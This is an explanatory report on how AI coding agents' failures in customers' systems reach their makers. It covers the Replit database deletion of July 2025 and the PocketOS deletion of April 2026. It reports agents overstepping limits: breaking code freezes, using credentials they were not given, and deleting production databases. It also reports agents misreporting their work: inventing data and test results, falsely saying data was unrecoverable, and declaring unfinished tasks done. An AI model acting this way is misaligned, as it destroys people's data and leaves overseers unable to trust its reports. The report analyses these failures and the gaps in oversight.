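# AI agents in customers' systems: how their failures reach the companies that made them

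## What an agent's makers can see once a customer runs it

A coding agent is a program that, on request, reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports what it did. Workflow agents do similar work in other business systems, such as order databases, ticket queues and mail. Both kinds consist of a language model, which produces text, and a program called the harness, which turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model. In 2025 and 2026, companies gave such agents access to systems their businesses depended on, and some agents deleted data there or violated instructions. The companies that build an agent can correct a fault only once they know about it. How soon they find out depends largely on who holds the session's records and what those records leave out.

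### One session, start to finish

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's own coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its example. Tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as intended. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. At each step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, the model returns the next command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation. A task can take dozens of these steps. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type, so a session that starts with tests can end up in a database or cloud account that the user's machine can access.

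When the agent finishes, it writes a short report and, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* puts it, "hands back something it believes works". The report draws on the same conversation that guided the work, so mistakes in that conversation carry over into the report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relates a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an interrupted task, found a nearly complete checklist, ticked off the remaining items and declared the job done, though neither attempt had changed any files. This is one anecdote, but a customer who reads only the final reports could not tell that session from a successful one.

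The damage a wrong command does depends on which system it runs in. Most software companies have a production system, the live one with real customers' data in it, and a development system, a separate copy for trying things out. A deleted table in development might take somebody an afternoon to fix. A credential is the password or key that opens either system, often a long string in a settings file, and any program that holds it can do whatever it permits. Backups are stored copies from which a company can restore lost data. An agent told to leave them alone can still delete them if it holds a credential that permits it. Backups help only if the same accident cannot reach them, which is why Jarmak wants no credential within an agent's reach to be able to delete or overwrite them.

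### Who holds which record

The model developer trains the model, and the product maker builds the harness and sells the agent. Anthropic does both for Claude Code, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, sends prompts and pieces of code to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to its *Privacy and data*. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says these requests go through Cursor's servers first, even when the customer uses its own API key and pays the model developer directly.

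When a customer runs an agent on its own work, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google may host the customer's databases and may also serve the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider, not Anthropic, as the data processor when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version.

| Party | Prompts and replies | Commands run | Files and databases afterwards |
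|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Receives them, unless a cloud provider serves the model; storage depends on the model and the contract | The command as the model wrote it, and whatever output the harness returned | Only what that output shows |
| Product maker | Receives them if its servers handle the requests | The same text, though support staff may need the customer's consent to read it | Nothing more, unless it also hosts them |
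| Customer | The transcript, until somebody deletes it | The transcript, plus system logs if it keeps them | Can look directly |
| Cloud provider | Receives them if it serves the model | Requests that reach its own services | Stores what it hosts, usually without the reason for a change |

The customer has the fullest record of what the agent did. Claude Code writes every message, action and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, where it stays for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Besides the conversation itself, the program sends Anthropic figures on speed, reliability and usage, which contain no code or file paths, and a separate log of errors. These records help with finding crashes, but a deletion that runs exactly as written raises no error and so doesn't appear in the error log. A customer's administrators can collect more detail for themselves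 by sending session data to a collector of their choice, as Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes.

The conversation reaches the servers that run the model, and is sometimes stored there. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has since June 2026 kept prompts to its strongest models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days, though by default none of its staff can read them.

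Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to clear the test orders out of the development database. The login fails, so the agent connects with another credential it finds in a settings file, deletes 1,214 rows from a table called "orders" and gets back a line confirming the number. The credential is for the production database, but the conversation could read exactly the same if it were for a spare copy, because nothing in the session has to show whether the table is live. An address containing "prod" would be a hint, but an engineer at the company that made the agent could not rely on it without knowing how the shop names its machines.

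Anthropic ran into this limit in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Claude rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. The researchers had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. They also could not distinguish actions in production from tests of the agent, or determine whether anybody executed the financial trades that Claude ordered. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, they could follow whole sessions from start to finish. A developer that also makes the product can therefore see the order of events, which helps a good deal, but in the shop's case it would still have only the word "orders" and a number.

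The transcript can omit the setting of events, and it can also be wrong about the events themselves. Jarmak describes an agent that asks a ticket service to open a ticket. The service opens it, but the agent's program stops before recording the answer. The transcript then contains an unanswered request, or no request at all, while the ticket exists. A single line in the log may also stand for a script that touched thousands of files. To record what such programs do, *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that logs network traffic and system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) found that existing tools that trace prompts miss what happens outside the agent's own process, while those that monitor the operating system don't show what the agent was trying to do. Combining the two would give a far better account of a failure, but the recording has to happen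 where the commands run, which in a private deployment is usually on the customer's side.

### The detection window

With so little in view, a maker often has to wait for somebody to tell it. The detection window, the time from the first misbehaviour until a company able to correct it knows of it, has three steps: the customer notices, the customer reports the problem where a maker will see it, and the maker recognises the report as a fault of the agent. Repair comes after. For the shop, the times might run like this:

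- **Monday, 10:04.** The agent deletes the rows. Two minutes later it reports that the test orders are gone.
- **Wednesday, 15:00.** A bookkeeper cannot find last week's orders. Noticing has taken 53 hours. That night the developer restores the table from a backup.
- **Thursday, 09:00.** The developer finds the command in the transcript and writes to the product maker's support address, 18 hours after the bookkeeper's discovery.
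- **The following Tuesday, 11:00.** After several messages about versions and settings, an engineer at the product maker confirms that the agent picks up credentials nobody told it to use. Recognition has taken another 122 hours.
- **The Monday after that.** The product maker releases a version that asks before using a credential it was not given.

The window was open for just over eight days, and other customers kept running the same version during that time. The shop got its data back on the third day, before anyone outside had heard of the problem, so Thursday's report did little for the shop, and a busier developer might have skipped it.

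A user can notice a loss without knowing what caused it. In the forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user describes returning to a folder and finding it empty. Thinking this was a glitch, the user downloaded the project again, asked the agent for help with a build problem and lost everything a second time. The user still could not tell whether the agent or the operating system had deleted the files, and asked the forum.

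Makers can have trouble recognizing a failure even after a customer reports it. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 told Google's forum that a command from the company's coding agent had wiped the contents of many files and that the undo function had not restored them. The person who replied said they could not reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version, the operating system and any logs. These usual questions suit ordinary software better than agents. A language model may answer the same request with a different command the next time, so a failed attempt to reproduce the damage is weak evidence that it never happened. Delays can also have causes other than missing information from customers. Anthropic took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause of one Claude Code bug that appeared only in stale sessions.

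### What a complaint brings with it

The amount of evidence a company receives with a complaint depends on how the customer reports it. Feedback sent from inside the product can include the most. In Claude Code, the `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and can open a public bug report at the same time. The command is off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The pop-up question about how a session is going sends only a rating, unless the user agrees to a second question about uploading the transcript.

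A support ticket contains what the customer writes, and perhaps a key for looking up the session. Cursor's *Reporting a bug* calls this key a request ID and explains what Cursor's staff can find with it. If the customer has agreed to share data, staff can see the whole conversation and each action. If the customer uses Privacy Mode, which is the default for teams, staff can see which model ran, whether a tool failed (but not which one), and faults in Cursor's own servers that are unrelated to what the agent did. The shop's deletion succeeded, so under Privacy Mode the session would look normal to staff.

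Turning on sharing afterwards does not let Cursor see the earlier request. Cursor therefore asks users to turn it on, repeat the actions that caused the problem and send the new ID. This is sensible when an agent keeps editing the wrong file. After the loss of a live table, however, the user has to build a safe copy of the system to repeat those actions, and the agent may not make the same error again.

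In the thread *Cursor Potentially Deleted all of my Files*, a user running a November 2025 version of Cursor had asked it to move one file, found all the files gone and asked the company to check its server logs. The user was given ways to recover the files, then asked to switch Privacy Mode off and send a request ID. If Privacy Mode had been on during the deletion, the company could have learned almost nothing from that ID. The user never replied, and the forum automatically closed the thread 22 days after the last message.

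Bug trackers are lists of reported faults, often public, that developers work through. A good entry lets a stranger reproduce the problem. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, judged entries by whether they gave a summary, the affected component, the triggering conditions, the steps to reproduce, the observed and expected behaviour, and the environment. Maintainers had confirmed 25.51% of 120,918 reports to 101 open-source projects as valid. The rest include reports on which no maintainer gave a clear verdict, so they can't all be called false, and the projects cover all sorts of software. The figure still gives an idea of how much sorting is needed to identify faults from filed reports.

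For coding agents, the sorting also depends on what counts as a fault. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, started with 26,675 entries from the public trackers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They kept 3,864 closed bug reports after removing duplicates, cases of user error and other entries. They counted a model's misreading of an instruction as a bug only if it recurred consistently, and otherwise as instability in the model's predictions. They remarked that users rarely report such errors, but this does not establish that the errors are rare, since users may see no point in filing them. The rule is the researchers' own, and the three companies may not share it. But an engineer who applied it to the shop's complaint could attribute the deletion to a one-off misjudgement by the model, or to a developer who left a production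 key in a settings file, and close the ticket. The detection window would then stay open even though the maker had the report.

A customer can report a failure in a public post, on a social network or a blog, without going through a form or a support queue. The post shows whatever its author chooses to include, often screenshots, and it reaches the maker only if somebody there sees it or enough readers pass it on. The customer whose database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025 complained this way.

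## Replit, July 2025: a deleted database and a public post

Replit, a company in Foster City, California, sells an agent that builds web applications in a browser. The customer describes a program in ordinary language, the agent writes it, and Replit runs it on its own systems with a database attached. Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding, as this way of working is called, and some of its customers could not program. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people starting software companies, tried the agent in July 2025.

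### Nine days with the agent

On 12 July, Lemkin blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He was using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, and from the 13th he posted about the project on X. In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. By 17 July he was also complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test results, according to posts collected in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

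He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program. Software companies often do this just before a release, and they can enforce it by taking away people's permission to make changes. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that a file of standing instructions called `replit.md` contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", which the agent quoted back to him. Nothing in Replit's software stopped the agent from running a command during the freeze.

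The deletion probably happened late on Thursday 17 July. In a post dated the 18th, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages "yesterday" and that the agent had then deleted the production database. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) dates the loss to the 18th. Lemkin noticed because a batch job, a program that processes many records in one run, had failed, and he pressed the agent to explain why. It first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since his last login. It then admitted to running `npm run db:push` without permission and destroying the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

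A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match a description in the code. If the two disagree, it can remove whole tables along with the rows in them. That would explain the loss, but it conflicts with the agent's own account. In screenshots quoted by heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it ran the command because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". The command can't have caused the loss if the tables were already empty. Perhaps an earlier query had failed and made them look empty, or perhaps the agent's explanation is wrong. A language model asked to explain its own actions writes something plausible, and may have no better access to the cause than the customer has. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later confirmed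 that the agent had deleted the data, but only Replit's records of the session could establish the rest.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin found that the rollback did work, and said so on X on 18 July. Replit (2025) had announced "time travel" and previews of checkpoints, which are saved states of a project, in mid-May. Neon, which supplied the technology, explained at the time that each checkpoint held both code and data. Even after Lemkin's correction, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost, and in an article of 23 July Athrappully still reported that Lemkin could not reverse the changes.

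Lemkin resumed working with the agent on the 19th. On the 20th he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, then reported that the agent had broken his freeze again seconds later.

### How the news reached Replit

Lemkin's posts of 18 July named Replit's account and included screenshots of the agent's admissions. Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on Sunday 20 July. His post began "We saw Jason's post" and called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He added that he had contacted Lemkin "the moment I saw this on Friday morning", the 18th, so he knew within a day of the deletion. The public saw no response for two more days. The Register asked Replit for comment and, when it went to press, had found nothing about the matter on the company's own social media accounts.

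The detection window was longer than that if it starts when the agent first ignored a freeze. According to Lemkin, the agent was already ignoring freezes when he started work that Thursday.

Neither the press reports nor SaaStr's own account of the episode mentions a support ticket from Lemkin. The nearest thing to one is an apology that, according to Athrappully, the agent wrote at Lemkin's request and sent to the Replit team. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places this email on the eighth day of the trial, before Lemkin discovered the deletion. If it arrived, somebody at Replit could have read about the agent's misbehaviour before Friday, though it is unknown whether anyone opened it. It would have been a poor report, since Lemkin complained that it was full of half-truths and left out the worst facts.

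Masad mentioned no internal alert. His wording suggests that he found out from the post, though an engineer at Replit could have noticed something earlier. NDTV reported that he promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so the company had evidently not finished working that out on the Sunday. Replit's blog post about the changes it made, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, refers to Lemkin's case but is mostly about new features.

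The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin complained to Replit, and the published accounts do not mention anyone reporting the incident to Anthropic.

### What Replit could see and what it was watching for

Replit had more of the evidence within reach than most product makers do. Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit, with its agent and its database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The conversation, the commands, the code and the data were all on systems that Replit ran or paid for, and Replit already measured Lemkin's use of the agent closely enough to bill him to the cent. In the online shop's case, the agent's maker would have seen the word "orders" and a number. Replit could have found the freeze in `replit.md` and the command that followed it, and counted the rows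 in the tables before and after.

Such records are of little use to a company unless a person or a program searches them for losses, and nothing Replit said about the case indicates that it had such a check in July 2025. Searching for the command alone would not have worked, because an agent may run it whenever a customer asks for a feature that needs a new column in a table.

Replit also could not have raised an alarm each time an agent changed live data, because until after the incident its apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. Deleting a customer's test rows would have been the same operation on the same database as deleting the real ones. A better check might have combined several signs, such as a published app, a standing instruction against changes, and tables that drop from some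 2,400 rows to none. Replit could have built that with ordinary software in 2025, but only if someone there had anticipated this particular accident.

Replit already knew that its agent might destroy things nobody had asked it to destroy. Two months before the deletion, in the blog post that introduced checkpoints for whole apps, the company announced that it was sandboxing the agent, confining it at the operating-system level so that it could not erase key files by accident. The sandbox did not protect rows in a database that the agent had full permission to change.

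### Was it the customer's fault?

The Stack was much less sympathetic to Lemkin. It described the app as a pet project that hardly counted as "production" and asked whether he had read the manual. Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, so a few minutes' reading would have shown that the agent's claim about the database was wrong. Lemkin conceded some of this. According to heise online, he said that the records were real but the app was a demo. He later told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim. He had also kept real records within reach of an agent that, by his own account, was constantly ignoring his freezes, which is harder to excuse than not reading a guide.

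Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never be possible, which places the fault in the product's design rather than with the customer. That may partly have been graciousness, since he was a chief executive answering a customer whose post had drawn almost 2.5 million views. But Replit also began changing how its databases worked that same weekend, which it probably would not have done if it thought the customer's carelessness was to blame.

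Reading the manual would not have protected the live data. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer whose app was already live asked how to make improvements without overwriting customers' data. Someone replied that development and production ought to have separate databases, but that Replit did not directly allow it. A careful customer could have set up a second database with another supplier, but that is a lot to expect of people who were being sold a way to make software without programming. Even Lemkin, who has spent his career around software companies, had assumed that the databases were separate. The criticism is partly fair about the recovery, because the documentation was right and the customer believed the agent, but Masad's version is more convincing about the deletion itself.

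### The repairs

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* compares each change with what had gone wrong. The largest change was the separation of development and production databases, so the same mistaken command would now empty a copy rather than the production database. Replit began rolling this out over the weekend of 19 and 20 July, and the feature was in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* appeared.

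When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any structural changes in the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. So an agent that deletes a table in development can cause the customer to lose live data despite the separation, but only after a person publishes the new version. For some older databases, the customer has to switch on the separate production database when publishing, according to Replit's *Production databases*.

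Another change concerned the false statement about recovery. Masad's explanation was that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, and Replit set about making it search the company's documentation before it answered. This would not have prevented the deletion, but it could have spared Lemkin the time he spent believing that his data was gone. It assumes that the agent was wrong because it was uninformed. That fits the claim about rollback well enough, and it does not fit the invented data and false test results of the days before, which no manual would have corrected. (Agents from other companies misreport their work too.)

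The backups that Masad mentioned already existed, but how much they help depends on how soon the customer notices a loss. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on the Core plan, which Lemkin was paying for, seven days of history for restoring a production database. Lemkin noticed within a day or so because a job failed. If the agent had damaged a table that he looked at once a month, he would have noticed too late to restore it from that history.

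After the agent broke the freeze, Masad promised a mode in which the customer could talk to the agent and plan without any risk to the code, which became Plan Mode. A list of articles published with Sawers (2026) dates coverage of Plan Mode to 1 October 2025, some ten weeks after the promise. In this mode the agent discusses and outlines work but changes nothing, so the customer no longer has to rely on it to obey an instruction in capital letters. SaaStr doubted that this was a real freeze. The doubt is reasonable, because a customer who wants the agent to work on one part of an app and leave another alone has to return to the ordinary mode, where the protection is again an instruction.

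These changes all make a deletion less likely or easier to reverse, but none of them gives Replit a way to learn of the next one. SaaStr listed real-time monitoring of agents' behaviour among the things still missing from products of this kind. The separate databases should make such monitoring easier. Once agents have no legitimate reason to delete rows in production, any such deletion is worth an alert, which was not true while test data and live data shared a table.

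### Customers without an audience

The Stack reported that other Replit users shared Lemkin's complaint about freezes, and Masad wrote that the company had heard the "pain loud and clear". The number of people who had complained before July 2025 is not public, nor are the channels they used. Replit's user forum has several reports of lost data that drew far less attention than Lemkin's, but the replies mention the separate databases or the new safeguards, so they came after the company had begun its repairs.

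In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, the user jpascucci2 describes trying to follow a guide to separating development from production. The agent deleted a database partway through, which the user recovered. jpascucci2 had also copied a live app to work on it safely, and noticed only after a good while that the copy and the original shared a database. Changes made "almost recklessly" in the copy had been reaching the live app.

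In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent created another database for a customer and then reported that all the earlier data appeared to be lost. The customer asked whether Replit didn't now have safeguards against this, but tended to blame the nature of the work more than the company. Another member pointed out that Replit kept backups. The customer hadn't known this, and had already given up on the data because it could be redone. People who take a loss this calmly may never file a complaint, and the maker would then have to find the failure in its own records.

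The closest parallel to Lemkin's case is the thread *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, whose author had built an app for a client. The agent deleted the client's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. The author opened a support ticket, waited 24 hours without progress, and feared that the period for restoring the data would run out. This is one person's account, and it is unclear from the thread why support was slow. People who replied recommended a rollback, and one blamed vague prompting. The author was still asking for someone at Replit to step in.

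## PocketOS, April 2026: one deletion, three suppliers

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. None of the three suppliers could have reconstructed the whole sequence of events from its own records. Replit, by contrast, held nearly all the evidence when its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, because it had built the agent and also hosted the data.

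### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the deletion on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers get them. A credential there did not match, and the agent tried to get past the error by deleting a volume, the block of storage on which Railway keeps a customer's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent needed a token, a credential for Railway's API, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted everything else. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. The backups on Railway appeared to have been deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could still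 use was three months old.

It is not clear why a job in staging reached production. When Crane asked the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, inferred that they did, in which case a person tidying up staging could have made the same mistake. The agent's reply deserves the same doubt as the Replit agent's explanation. Many headlines called it a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* treats it as generated text. The reply may not even have come from the session that made the deletion, a possibility that an interviewer for ServiceNow, a business software company, raised with Crane.

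The agent's claim that it broke a rule is easier to check. It quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git is the program that stores a project's history). A request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover the deletion. But Crane later showed the interviewer the project's full rules file, which, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, also directly banned destructive commands that the user had not requested.

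### Friday 24 April

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In a post dated Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon". He also called it a Friday afternoon and placed it one day after an announcement Railway made on 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing gives the same date for the deletion.

Some sources give other dates. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", though the 25th was a Saturday. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes Sunday as the day after the incident, probably because Crane's post had appeared on Saturday. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April, when the press was covering the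 story. An error of a day or more matters here because Crane got his data back in about two days.

The OECD's entry, like much of the coverage, also mentions a 30-hour outage. Crane's "30+ hours" was the time that had passed when he wrote, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS was running again from the old backup, with three months of bookings missing. The software was therefore down for less time than the figure suggests, although the data was missing for longer.

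### What each supplier could see

Cursor's servers pass requests on to the model, so the conversation went through them, including the failed credential, the files the agent opened, the command it wrote and Railway's answer. The conversation may not have shown what the volume contained. The volume's identifier is a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and if the agent's explanation is right, the model itself misidentified it as a staging volume. If PocketOS used Privacy Mode, the session would have looked normal to Cursor's support staff, as the online shop's would.

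Anthropic received the same text from Cursor, as part of the traffic of one very large customer. How much of it Anthropic kept would depend on its contract with Cursor. Anthropic could not see PocketOS's account at Railway. Still, anyone at Anthropic who read the text could have seen a model use a credential meant for another purpose to delete something nobody had mentioned, which is the behaviour Anthropic is best placed to change.

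Railway, which hosted the volume, had the other half of the evidence: a record of the deletion, which Crane could later view on his dashboard. But the request came with a valid token, so the API handled it like any command from a person or a deployment script, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nothing in the request showed that a language model had written it or that the job was supposed to concern staging.

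Only Crane could reconstruct what had happened, because he had the session log, the rules file, the file with the token and Railway's record of the deletion. He went through all of them on screen for ServiceNow, which concluded that no system had been monitoring everything involved. ServiceNow sells a product for that purpose, but its conclusion fits this case.

A supplier with only half the evidence might still have been able to stop the deletion. Railway could have checked whether a running service was using the volume. Cursor's software could have held back any command containing `volumeDelete` until a person approved it, even with no information about what was on the volume.

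### Ten minutes to report, two days to recover

According to *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a post on ServiceNow's forum, Crane watched the agent delete the database. Within ten minutes he had publicly tagged Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X. The table combines the accounts of Crane, Abdelwahab and Leib.

| When | Who | Channel | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
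| Friday 24 April | Crane | Public post on X | Tells Railway of the deletion |
| Time not given | Cooper | Reply on X | "That 1000% shouldn't be possible" |
| Saturday 25 April | Crane | Long post on X | Sets out his case; still no answer about recovery |
| Sunday 26 April | Cooper | Direct message to Crane | Railway has recovered the data |
| Monday 27 April | Cooper | Post on X | Railway is working on a product called Guardrails |
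| Tuesday 28 April | Abdelwahab | Railway's blog | Explains the deletion and the changes to the API |
| Wednesday 29 April | Cooper | Statement to ABC News | A "rogue customer AI" used a token with full permissions |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's good news with the date 27 April. Time zones may explain the date, since late Sunday in the United States is already Monday in Europe.

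Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed that Cooper had acted fast "the moment he found out". That is hard to reconcile with Crane's post from the day before, in which he quotes Cooper's reply on X and, several paragraphs later, complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Perhaps Cooper replied hastily without realising how bad the loss was. Either way, the 30 minutes cover only the restoration, and most of the two days passed before someone who could order it took up the case.

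The data had survived. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups. But the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Both gave the impression that the data was beyond recovery, which is what the agent had wrongly told the customer in the Replit case. The staff in touch with Crane could not correct that impression for more than a day.

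Railway changed its API within the week. Deletions requested through it now wait 48 hours, as deletions from the dashboard already did, and customers can undo them during that time. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that restores a database to a chosen moment as a separate copy, leaving the original unchanged.

When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it could find no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. ABC News asked both companies for comment on the 29th. Crane's post mentions contacting Railway and a lawyer, but not reporting the deletion to Cursor or Anthropic. Both companies may have learned of it from X. At the latest, they would have learned of it from ABC's request, five days after the deletion.

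The detection window therefore differs in length between suppliers. Railway learned of the deletion within minutes, if anyone there read Crane's first post, and it fixed its own part of the problem. That fix doesn't protect a Cursor customer whose database is with another provider, where an agent might find and use a stray token just as easily.

### Where should the complaint go?

A customer in Crane's position first has to work out which company made what. Two journalists who covered the story got this wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Leib describes it as Railway's code editor and credits it with safeguards that Railway had introduced. A reader who trusted either article could easily send a complaint to the wrong company. The companies involved can also change. By the end of August, SpaceX owned Cursor, and OpenAI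 had announced that it would withdraw its models from the product (Mink, 2026).

Even if a complaint reaches the right company, an engineer there could honestly close it without recognising a fault, because each supplier can point to somebody else's part in the deletion. Railway executed a valid request made with a valid token. Cursor did not put the token in PocketOS's files or decide what the token permitted. Anthropic supplied a model and left Cursor to choose which commands run without approval.

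In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed the customer's AI and token, but also admitted that the endpoint lacked the usual delay. PocketOS had blamed "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers" in a notice on its website, according to a Hacker News commenter who copied the notice and objected that PocketOS's own tooling had started the incident. The rental firms had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so the notice may have been the only explanation they got at first.

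Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He promised a separate article on the responsibility of the model, and so of Anthropic. The AI Incident Database accurately lists Crane as the deployer and Anthropic as the developer, but this does not settle who should have fixed what.

### Crane's case and the case against him

Crane's strongest complaint is about Railway. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from the dashboard, so it knew that people delete things by mistake. It had not extended the same protection to its API, although it was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. Abdelwahab calls the endpoint a legacy one, but it still carried out deletions immediately.

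Crane overstated his case when he wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that work only within one workspace, project or environment. But these kinds restrict only where a token works, so a token for one project could presumably still delete that project's volumes. Abdelwahab also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create one gave the widest access.

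Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete, such as approval by text message. Programmers on Hacker News made fun of this. They objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE" and that an agent trying to finish its task would supply the confirmation itself. Neither objection applies to approval by text message. Railway's delay is simpler and works no matter who sends the request, as long as somebody notices the deletion within two days.

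Crane criticised Cursor, citing its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" and its Plan Mode, which, like Replit's, is supposed to be read-only. He added that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. His long post doesn't claim that PocketOS was using Plan Mode, but a commenter on Hacker News quoted another post in which he said the agent was in plan mode when it deleted the database. Another commenter thought he was lying. If Crane is right, a mode sold as read-only allowed a deletion, which would be a worse failure than anything in his long post. The session log would be needed to settle the matter.

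Critics could fault PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it and for having no recent backup that it controlled itself. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* called Railway's all-purpose tokens a terrible idea, but also expressed surprise that Crane had stored one in his code. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) points out that PocketOS's configuration required no human approval for irreversible commands. Several people on Hacker News complained that Crane accepted none of the blame. He replied there that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed its keys were protected and trusted the backups of a widely used provider.

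Railway's 48-hour delay would have saved the data on its own. A nightly copy with another company would have reduced the apparent loss from three months to a day at most without any help from a supplier, and only PocketOS could have arranged that. A narrower token might have made no difference if staging and production really shared the volume. An approval step would have worked only if the approver had read the command.

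Crane is therefore mostly to blame for how much he stood to lose, and Railway for making it so easy to lose. Neither failing explains why the agent looked for another credential instead of stopping and reporting the error. ServiceNow's article faults everything around the model but not the model itself, which lets Anthropic and Cursor off too lightly. Some customers will always leave credentials where an agent can find them, and they are safer if the agent asks before using one.

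### Customers without an audience

Crane's long post, which had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, probably sped up the recovery. Railway's staff had gone more than 30 hours without an answer. Within about a day of the post, the chief executive had stepped in and the data was back. Staff may already have been close to a solution, but the restoration took only half an hour, which suggests that the difficulty was getting the right person's attention.

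Other customers can expect less, according to Railway's *Support* page. Railway does not guarantee a reply to customers on its cheapest plans. Pro customers usually get help within 72 hours, but private threads take longer because only Railway's employees can see them. Railway promises to acknowledge an outage within an hour only to customers with Business Class support, which is open to those who spend $5,000 a month. Crane had all his data back in less time than a Pro customer may wait for a first answer. Chen's *Support Engineering Is Engineering*, an older, undated post, describes a company with more than 500,000 users that had just hired its second support engineer. Railway now puts its community at over 1.8 million.

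The new undo window makes support less important for customers who notice a deletion quickly. But the window is shorter than the usual wait for a reply from support, and the online shop's bookkeeper, who found the orders missing after 53 hours, would have been too late to use it. A customer like that would need Railway's staff to look for a disaster backup.

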